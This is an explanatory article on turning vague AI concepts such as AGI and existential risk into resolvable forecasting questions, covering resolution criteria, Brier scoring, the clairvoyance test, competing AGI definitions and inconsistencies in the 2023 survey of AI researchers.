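# Turning vague AI concepts into forecasting questions: human-level AGI, existential risk and "AI going well"

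## What makes a forecasting question answerable

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern three things: when machines will match human abilities, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and whether the technology will turn out well for humanity. Researchers survey experts on these questions, and forecasting platforms open them to anyone. The answers are usually a year or a percentage, but the terms in the questions are much less precise. "Human-level AI", "existential catastrophe" and "AI going well" can each refer to several different events, so two people who both answer "30%" may be estimating the probability of different events. Replacing such a term with something people can observe and check a forecast against is usually called operationalization.

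### The parts of a question

An answerable forecasting question has four parts: an event, a deadline, resolution criteria (written rules for what would make the answer yes, no or a particular value) and a resolver (the person, panel or organisation that applies those rules). *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 forecasting questions that AI models wrote about the last months of 2025. One asked whether the US National Hurricane Center's summary of that year's North Atlantic season would list at least 15 named storms at 23:59 UTC on 30 November. The event is an entry in a public document, the deadline is a specific minute, the criteria name the document and the number of storms, and almost anybody could act as resolver.

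Metaculus, a forecasting website that collects probabilities from thousands of users, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two careful readers should expect the same outcomes to count; otherwise one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Only the site's administrators can resolve its public questions. They resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and as "Annulled" when the question itself is unclear even though the state of the world is clear enough. In neither case does anyone get a score. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, even though moderators review questions before publication. They estimate a rate of about 4% for their own machine-written questions, based on a sample of 100 in which a human checker would have annulled three.

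*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, includes a prompt that tells the model to first identify the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date, because a forecast of the wrong quantity "scores zero however sound the reasoning".

### Scoring

Once the resolver has settled the answer, a scoring rule is used to score each forecast. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave the storm question 80% would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the summary listed 15 storms, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it didn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

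Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that yes is 70% likely but states a probability q, their expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7. Stating 90% to look decisive raises it to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that encouraging honesty was the purpose of Brier scoring in the forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, which his team, the Good Judgment Project, won.

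About 29% of the questions in the Bosse set resolved yes, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and gave 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, working from web research, scored 0.134. Calculating either score requires someone to record each outcome as 1 or 0, and they have no way to choose if the question is vague.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a simple check for vagueness, which Ronald Howard set out in 1988. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. This imaginary clairvoyant knows every event and measurable quantity, past, present and future, but has no judgment. Forecasters tend to credit the test to Tetlock, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require questions to pass it.

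The clairvoyant could not answer "Will there be human-level AI by 2030?" without asking what it means, even with the test results, running costs and errors of every AI system that anyone will ever build. "By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, which is easy to fix. "There be" is a bigger problem, because a system might exist inside one company for months before anyone outside can use it, or engineers might know how to build it but choose not to. "Human-level" is the least clear, because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a leading specialist, whether the tasks include ones that need hands, whether one system has to do them all, or how much it may cost.

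Suppose that in December 2029 the clairvoyant sees a system that drafts contracts better than most lawyers, can't install a boiler, and costs more per hour than a lawyer and a plumber together. The clairvoyant knows every fact about this system but still can't say whether the answer is yes. If the question's author doesn't define the phrase, each forecaster will privately decide what it means. Metaculus gives another example of an AI question that has trouble passing the test, which is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators didn't supply. The answer would be good to know, but nobody has written down how to tell one kind of AI goal from another.

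Forecasters began the AI forecasting dictionary, an open-source collection of definitions, in 2019 to supply such meanings. Its entry for "automatable" covers any job that a machine could do better than a worker of middling skill, even at up to 10,000 times the cost, "with 6 months of training or less". This is much closer to a definition that a clairvoyant could use, but it is unclear whether the six months of training apply to the machine or the employee.

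Passing the test is also not enough in practice, because real resolvers aren't clairvoyant. Bosse and colleagues had a question on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to a sanctions list within eleven weeks, under either of two named orders. The question has a definite answer, but the AI agents that served as resolvers got it wrong. Finding no news of additions doesn't show that there were none, and the list is in a database that such agents handle badly. Metaculus moderators reject a question if settling it would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes, unless the question is important.

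### Ambiguous, mismatched and uncompelling questions

Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Rethink Priorities, 2021) sorts the faults of forecasting questions into three overlapping kinds. An ambiguous question has criteria that leave it unclear how the question should resolve under some outcomes. A mismatched question may have clear criteria, but its resolution can fail to answer what the asker wanted to know. (Gil calls these questions "misaligned", a word that has another meaning in discussions of AI.) An uncompelling question interests too few forecasters.

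Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris. They bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product (meat grown from cells) for less than $100. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* records a case that is hard to judge even under these seemingly specific terms. On 19 December 2020, a private members' club in Singapore began selling nuggets of roughly 70% cultured chicken for about $17. By October 2021 it had stopped, citing production delays.

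The bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat "by the end of 2021" put a number on the price, but its ordinary words made it hard to settle. The answer was yes if any period of regular sales before the deadline counted, and no if sales had to be continuing at the deadline. It was also unclear what "sells" meant, because one test kitchen at first gave its cultured meat away. An arbiter tightened the wording and ruled, but according to Gil was not certain afterwards of having ruled correctly. A similar question, Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), has no "regularly" in its title, and it resolved yes with the date of that first sale in Singapore.

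Gil illustrates mismatch with a contract on Tradesports, an online exchange where people traded on future events. The contract would pay out if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace before the end of July 2006, and the US Department of Defense had to confirm it. North Korea launched seven missiles on 4 July. According to a letter in National Review from a reader with a small stake in the contract, the department acknowledged the launches and said that the missiles had landed in the Sea of Japan. It did not explicitly say that any had left North Korean airspace, though they almost certainly had to in order to land there. Tradesports repeatedly asked for such a statement and learned that it would not get one, because the specifics were a matter of national security. The contract resolved no.

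During the dispute, the last trade was at 33.5, where 100 means a certain yes. Nobody in the market seriously doubted that the launches had happened, so by then the price measured the chance that the Pentagon would issue a statement or that Tradesports would relent.

Gil doesn't think the author of the contract was careless, and that seems fair. Defense Department reports usually do follow missile launches, so they were a reasonable proxy, meaning a measurable event that stands in for the one the asker cares about. Almost every question relies on some proxy, even an election question that resolves on credible media reports, where the gap between the reports and the result is normally too small to matter. Some proxies can diverge further than others from the event they stand in for, and a decade or more gives them plenty of time to do so. For example, an organisation whose reports settle the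 question may change its methods or its leadership.

An uncompelling question may attract few forecasts and little thought, even if it is well drafted, because Metaculus users forecast largely out of interest. The section "Deciding how precise to be and who resolves the question" further discusses the consequences of all three faults and who bears them.

### How technical questions go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, a page of advice that accompanies the AI forecasting dictionary, lists failures that occur in questions about technology. Besides ambiguity, it lists underspecification, where the criteria don't cover an outcome that could well occur. For example, a question might resolve yes if a reputable journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human transcribers. If an article then finds that the software is more accurate in a few domains and less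 accurate in most others, the criteria don't settle how the question resolves, even though each word in it is clear enough.

A question resolves spuriously when an outcome fits its wording but not its purpose. One example, adapted from a real Good Judgment Project question, is whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone. The question was meant to be about conflict between the several states that dispute the sea, but deaths from a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would also have counted. Another example is "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If the US government had taken over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, and Ford happened to have a self-driving research division, a literal-minded resolver could have said yes.

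Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the question can resolve exactly as its author intended while the forecast depends on something the author wasn't trying to measure. Someone who wants to track how well AI handles physical reasoning might ask when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human without hardcoded knowledge. However, few people care about the yearly Angry Birds competition, and its results have got worse in some years. A sensible forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether a competent team with money decides to try, so even an excellent forecast may carry almost no information about physical reasoning.

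A badly chosen threshold can also make a question uninformative. The dictionary's page compares asking when 100% of jobs will be automatable with asking when 99.999% will be. The two dates could be far apart, because a few odd occupations (its example is underwater basket weaving) might be hard to automate for reasons nobody cares about. Other thresholds are so extreme that everyone knows the answer. The world was certain to spend less than $100 trillion on AI research and development in 2020, but a threshold between $30 billion and $100 billion might have been informative.

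The last item on the list applies directly to forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who wants a good score on whether the world will end in a given year should enter the lowest number the platform allows, whatever they believe, because nobody will be around to collect the reward for a correct yes. The "yes" term in the Brier sum above drops out of the expected score, and what remains is smallest at q = 0, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to be honest.

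### Exact questions about the wrong thing

The missile contract would have passed the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant could have announced in advance, without using any judgment, that the Defense Department would never issue the required confirmation, so the answer was no. Annulment rates also miss this kind of fault, because the contract resolved according to its rules and would be counted as a success. The 8% and 4% above measure only one kind of failure, and there is no comparable figure for how often a question resolves cleanly on something its author didn't care about. According to a reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it is "not uncommon" on Metaculus for a technicality to produce a resolution at odds with a fairly clear common-sense answer.

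Tetlock called this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers wanted to know whether the eurozone was stable, but a tournament could only ask about things like Spanish bond yields, which are easy to resolve but are weak evidence about the eurozone as a whole. Critics compared the practice to a drunkard searching for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Bosse and colleagues list "unambiguously resolvable" as a primary quality of a good question and "decision-relevant" as a secondary one. That order makes sense for testing AI forecasters, but someone who wants to learn about the future of AI has to care about both.

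For that person, a proxy is good to the extent that it comes true if the event they care about happens, and fails to come true if it doesn't. More precise wording doesn't guarantee either. A question about human-level AI can specify its test, date and resolver, and resolve without dispute, but the result may still not match whether the event its author cared about has happened.

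## Choosing which event "human-level AI" refers to

Anyone writing a question about human-level AI has to choose among many possible events before writing any criteria. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, "grease a car, play office politics" and tell jokes. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* mentions this prediction and the later "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most researchers now talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, it appealed to people who thought that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue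 had narrowed their field too much. People who shared that view could still disagree about how capable or how broad the new machine should be.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI. In one of them, Legg and Goertzel define AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper points out that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". A definition also has to settle what share of the tasks must be done, whether one system must do everything required, what the system may cost, and whether it only has to be possible, has to be in use, or has to be already changing the economy.

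More evidence about AI systems won't settle these choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they value different abilities. This matters less for forecasting, where a question needs only a stated choice that suits its purpose, not a universally correct one.

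### Which human

The most literal reading of "human-level" compares the machine with a median adult. Many people probably mean something like this, and testers can recruit median adults easily. But a median adult can't draft a contract or write software, so a system could match one at legal work and still be useless to a law firm. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of the skilled group, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists two higher levels, "Virtuoso" (99th percentile) and "Superhuman" (better than every human). The comparison group matters as much as the percentile, because a program that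 codes better than 95% of all adults might still be worse than almost every professional programmer.

A labour economist has reason to choose the typical professional as the baseline, because an employer compares a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. A safety researcher may care more about the best experts, since a system that matches them at AI research could help build its successors. A regulator needs a baseline that a testing body can measure, which favours professions with existing exams. However, Mitchell warns that a machine that does well on an exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score can.

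*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its baseline. This means one individual rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people, but the standard is still demanding, because a full score represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Some writers use "AGI" for two baselines. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies the term partially to AI that does most tasks at expert level, and fully to AI that does roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

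### Which tasks, and how many of them

Minsky's imagined machine could grease a car, but most recent definitions leave out physical work. Mitchell says this is because robots kept struggling with things like laundry and doorknobs while computers got better at mathematics. "AGI" then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues count physical skills as an optional bonus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call excluding physical tasks "particularly mysterious", because they are no harder to turn into tests than cognitive ones.

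Physical tasks are easy to test, since anyone can see whether there is coffee in the pot. But a safety researcher can have a good reason to leave them out of the definition, because a system without a robot body could still automate AI research or attack computer networks. If the definition also required folding laundry, the forecast date would be too late to be useful. The definition has to include physical tasks for a labour economist, whose subject includes plumbers and nurses, and for anyone who wants to know when AI could do without humans altogether.

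Another option is to count only economically valuable work. Tasks then have a natural weighting, which is what people pay for them, but this omits unpaid work and captures abilities like emotional intelligence only indirectly. The weights can also change with automation. If machines make a task very cheap, its share of the economy may shrink, so "most economically valuable work" can become a harder threshold to reach as automation advances. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs in a base year, as some do when they ask about automating over 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

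A definition can require most tasks, virtually all tasks or every task. Requiring only most tasks allows for gaps and so gives an earlier date, which suits someone who wants a warning. If every task is required, the date depends on the single hardest one, such as the underwater basket weaving mentioned earlier, but an economist can then conclude that no jobs remain in which humans have the advantage. Morris and colleagues grade performance in several steps but divide breadth only into "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism of this split. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

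An average score can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and in 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers note that a system could reach 90% while still scoring zero in that domain, and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the domain scores differently, so that strong domains can't make up for a very weak one.

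People's abilities are less uneven than AI systems' are. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and psychologists based their definition of general intelligence on that pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored this literature. The pattern is also why a short test can reveal a lot about a person. The same test can't be relied on to reveal as much about a machine, so a question about AI has to specify in more detail which tasks count.

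### One system or many, and at what cost

A labour economist has little reason to care if one program does all the work or a thousand specialised programs divide it, because the employer saves the same wages. A single general system matters more to a safety researcher, because it could combine skills nobody intended it to combine and learn tasks nobody built a machine for. Regulators may also prefer to ask about one system, since they can test it and hold its developer responsible.

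"One system" is hard to define because a language model may search the web, run other programs or send work to copies of itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call search tools and very long inputs "capability contortions" that make up for poor memory without fixing it. That objection makes sense if the aim is to measure a mind, but it matters much less to an employer who sees only the finished work.

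The first AI system that can do a job might need so much computing power that nobody would use it for ordinary work. An affordable one could come years later. A safety researcher should probably ignore cost, or set a very high limit, because a government or company might pay almost anything for a system that can do frontier research or break into a power grid. The dictionary entry for "automatable" in the previous section allows 10,000 times the human cost. An economist interested in wages needs a question about when AI can compete with human workers on cost. The question's wording must make clear whose wage is the benchmark and whether the system's price includes the people who check its work.

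### Possible, deployed or visible in the economy

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, distinguish three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the ability, but broad effects on society haven't appeared yet.
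- **Societal transformation onset:** AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

The gaps between these events can be long. When US factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045", and both could be right.

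Safety researchers usually need the capability date, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Morris and colleagues also prefer capability, because deployment depends on law and social acceptance as well as on technology. However, outsiders may not know when a system has reached the capability, and a laboratory test may not establish that it has. Deployment is easier for outsiders to observe. Transformation shows up in official statistics, which suits an economist, but the statistics come late and may not show how much of a change AI caused.

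Sarma and colleagues also mention that regulators could set a threshold for the computing power used to train a system. This is comparatively easy to administer, but a given amount of computing power doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability, and developers can design around the threshold.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose a milestone that depends on deployment and called this "a feature rather than a bug". Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. Someone who expects a long delay between AI being able to do the work and companies using it that way disagrees with Cotra about the future, and a forecasting question should expose that disagreement.

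### Eight definitions side by side

The table below compares eight definitions on these choices. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt introduced the definition based on top experts. Holden Karnofsky introduced the concept of transformative AI in 2016.

| Definition | Which human | Tasks and share | One system or many | Cost | Stage |
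|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HLMI:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Human workers | Every task | Many allowed | Below human | Possible |
| **FAOL:** machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Workers in each occupation | Every occupation | Many allowed | Below human | Possible, even if nobody has built them |
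| **OpenAI's charter:** "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Many allowed | Unstated | Unclear |
| **Levels of AGI ("Competent AGI"):** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Median adult with the skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | One | Unstated | Possible and demonstrated |
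| **Hendrycks and colleagues:** AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency" | Well-educated adult | Full marks in ten cognitive domains | One | Unstated | Possible and demonstrated |
| **Top-expert AI:** matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Unclear | Unstated | Possible |
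| **Growth-based transformative AI:** causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, often taken as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth | None | None named | Many allowed | Unstated | Visible in the economy |
| **Self-sufficient AI population:** if every human died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely | None | Everything needed to survive and multiply | Many | None | Deployed |

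The last two definitions don't compare AI with humans. For an economy that grows by 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration means 30% growth, whichever tasks the machines do to bring it about. Cotra's definition includes the AIs' physical infrastructure: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain it all. It is meant for people who worry about AI takeover, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down" as well.

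Even a defined term can be used inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues' summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Their chapter on definitions instead uses a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI that can do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They later apply this much weaker definition to a result from the Grace survey. They also say that FAOL requires machines to be deployed in the economy, although the survey wording only requires that the machines could be built. Anyone quoting an HLMI forecast should therefore copy the full sentence the respondents saw, because the abbreviation is used for two events that could be many years apart.

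Experts also add conditions that a definition doesn't state. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to their "Virtuoso" level, the 99th percentile, although the charter doesn't mention a percentile.

### How one system fares under each definition

Suppose a company builds a system that can do 95% of the tasks in remote jobs as well as someone at the 80th percentile of the professionals who do them. The system costs twice as much as a human and can't operate robots.

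The system doesn't qualify as HLMI or FAOL, because it can't do physical work and is too expensive even for desk work. It isn't top-expert AI either, because 95% might count as "virtually all", but the 80th percentile is well short of the best. It also isn't a self-sufficient population, because the power stations would eventually stop without humans to maintain them.

This system probably counts as Competent AGI. It performs well above the 50th percentile but below the 90th percentile required for "Expert", and its price and inability to do physical tasks don't count against it. The main doubt is whether the tasks in remote jobs are a representative sample of cognitive tasks, including learning new tasks.

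The definition in OpenAI's charter gives no clear answer. The system outperforms four in five professionals, but only at remote work. If "economically valuable work" includes building and nursing, the answer depends on whether remote tasks make up more than half the value of all work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The description of the system also omits how autonomous it is, and the definition leaves open whether a machine that does better work at twice the price "outperforms" a human.

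Hendrycks and colleagues would have to run their own tests to determine whether the system meets their definition of AGI. Good work in remote jobs suggests high scores for knowledge and reasoning, but the system might be relying on long inputs instead of real memory, and few remote jobs require anyone to keep a musical beat. The specification also doesn't establish whether the system is transformative AI, because that depends on its effects on the world. At double the human cost, most employers would have little reason to switch, though some would pay for speed or for work they can't find people to do.

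The answer is probably yes in one case, no in four, and still open in three. Making the system free to run would not by itself change any of the four noes. But if AI research is among the 95% of tasks, a safety researcher should take this system very seriously, because its owner could run thousands of copies of a good researcher. A question about HLMI would give that safety researcher little warning, so it would be better to ask about AI research directly.

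### Does "human-level" mean anything without a definition?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" isn't a definition, because humans differ enormously and nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks, a way of adding up abilities or a budget of resources for the comparison. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that omit these are undefined rather than false, and that forecasting a date for AGI is a "category error".

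The formal version of "system A is an AGI" is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ is a probability distribution over those tasks, Π is a performance score, and B is a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. Nine axioms set out what the system has to do. The breadth axiom requires the system to score at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from μ, so a system can fall short with probability up to δ and still satisfy the axiom.

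Majumdar's first theorem states that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and gives all the weight to each in turn. But a breadth requirement should rule out a distribution with only one task. The proof shows that the weights can matter, but not that they matter much among the weightings a sensible question author would consider.

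The second theorem concerns fragility. Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, as long as there is some task it fails. The proof mixes in a little of that task. However, the mathematics only works if the amount mixed in is larger than δ, so it can't be arbitrarily small. For example, suppose the definition tolerates a 5% failure rate and the system fails 1% of the time. If a failed task gets a share η of the new distribution, the failure rate becomes 0.01(1 − η) + η, which exceeds 0.05 only when η is above about 0.04. A tester would have to replace about 4% of the test with something the system can't do. A system that only just passes is fragile, but one with a comfortable margin isn't. (A similar theorem about robustness has the same kind of gap, because its last step only holds if the definition tolerates no failures at all.)

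Majumdar also says that no definition based on expected performance can hold for all distributions. This rests on a theorem that a system's worst expected score, over all possible weightings of the tasks, equals its score on its worst task. But it follows that a system that scores above θ on every task in T passes under any weighting. HLMI, which requires "every task", works this way. Majumdar objects that under such definitions, adding one very hard task to T can change whether a system passes. That is a fair objection, and a reason to fix the list of tasks in advance.

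The last major result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. The theorem applies to programs in general, including ones that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited time and computing power. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester can run the system. A resolver also has to judge only the few systems that exist, and can accept a small risk of error.

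Majumdar is right that the bare phrase would fail the clairvoyance test, and "tasks, weights, score and budget" is a useful list of what to specify. But forecasting a date is a category error only if the forecast comes without a definition, and the survey questions above include one. A term can also have clear cases without an exact threshold. Some people are tall by any reasonable standard, and a system that met all eight definitions in the table would be at least human-level by almost anyone's standard.

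### Grading the definitions

If several definitions are available, it would help to have a way of comparing them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes one called DAF-AGI. An assessor gives a definition a low, partial or high grade on five criteria:

- whether independent parties could test it and get the same result
- whether it requires breadth across domains that the author fixes in advance
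- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group
- whether its meaning stays stable over time

Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't add the grades into a total, since that would hide the disagreements the method is supposed to expose. The grades for five definitions are:

| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
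| Better than humans at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| François Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

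Aguilera Briones then considers a common argument that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition in the first row could support it. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require the whole range of abilities and found the systems lacking in long-term memory. The argument sounds strong because it uses the same reference group as their definition, but it only requires AI to do better on many tasks, which is an easier test.

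A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. These details mattered in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under the terms in force from 2019, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The two companies had also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions.

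DAF-AGI is a useful checklist, but there are reasons not to rely on its grades. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and graded them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other assessors would agree. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gets the top mark for testability, which looks generous because they expect different people to issue their own estimates of a system's score.

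More importantly for forecasting, none of the criteria covers whether the definition matches what the user cares about. The North Korean missile contract would have scored well on testability and having a clear standard. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, and says that forecasters should expect to weight them differently. A forecaster could keep the criteria for testing, standards and stability, and add one for relevance.

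### Dropping the term or keeping it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives practical reasons to drop "AGI" from policy. Abilities won't all arrive together, so there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, and a system could threaten national security without qualifying as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive. The paper proposes watching for three specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Sarma and colleagues likewise point out that dangerous abilities may come before AGI under any definition, and that the safety frameworks of several leading AI companies already refer to specific abilities.

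Other critics think the word "AGI" harms the discussion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues for the position in its title, and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Cotra tries to avoid the term because people keep weakening its meaning. When the writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, Cotra disagreed but didn't think the point was worth arguing about much. People disagree more about whether AIs could survive and multiply without humans. Many who say AGI is already here would find Cotra's expectations about such self-sufficient AI crazy.

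One reason to keep the term "AGI" is that people will go on asking when it will arrive, because companies state their goals in terms of it and some government policies refer to it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, responds to the term's vagueness by proposing a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI would need to match, so that researchers can measure progress towards it. A better reason to keep the term is that lists of specific abilities only cover the dangers somebody has already thought of. Morris and colleagues associate AGI with abilities that developers don't anticipate. Unlike a forecast about virology, a forecast about broad competence can cover some of those.

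The sensible compromise is to use "AGI" in a forecasting question's title, where it helps readers find the question, but not in the resolution criteria. A regulator deciding when to require security tests should ask about the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and can ignore robotics and wages. A labour economist should fix a list of occupations, a quality standard and a maximum cost. A safety researcher worried about risks nobody has listed still needs a broad definition. The top-expert definition is a reasonable starting point if the question writer adds a list of tasks and specifies how many failures "virtually all" allows.

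## Comparing AGI forecasts made under different definitions

The eight definitions above describe events of very different difficulty. Two people who agree about how AI will develop can therefore give different years for "AGI", and people who give the same year may still disagree sharply. A reader can often tell whether two forecasts conflict by checking whether one event requires the other.

### When one event requires another

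If event A can't happen without event B, then A can't be more likely than B to happen by a given date. For example, a robot that can do every household chore can fold laundry. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a robot by 2040 must also think there is at least a 50% chance of a laundry-folding robot by then. The year by which they give the laundry-folding robot a 50% chance therefore can't be later than 2040.

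When one forecast event requires another, comparing their dates shows whether the difference in definition could explain the gap. If the harder event has the later date, the definitions may explain the whole gap, although the forecasters could still disagree. If the harder event has the earlier date, the definitions can't explain it, so the forecasters must expect different things from AI, have had different evidence, or have been influenced differently by how the questions were asked. The comparison doesn't help with events such as a robot cooking and a car driving itself, because neither requires the other.

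The rule also holds for averages. If every respondent gives B at least as high a probability as A, the average for B will be at least as high as the average for A.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers breaks this rule. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, ran it in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, 15% of those reached. A journal version came out in October 2025, so the results are sometimes given a date two years after the survey.

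To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. They received 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the curves. They had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

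| Year in which the average forecast reaches | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. HLMI is therefore at least as hard to reach as FAOL, and its forecast date should be the same or later. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years earlier. HLMI had the earlier date in all three surveys, at both 10% and 50% probability.

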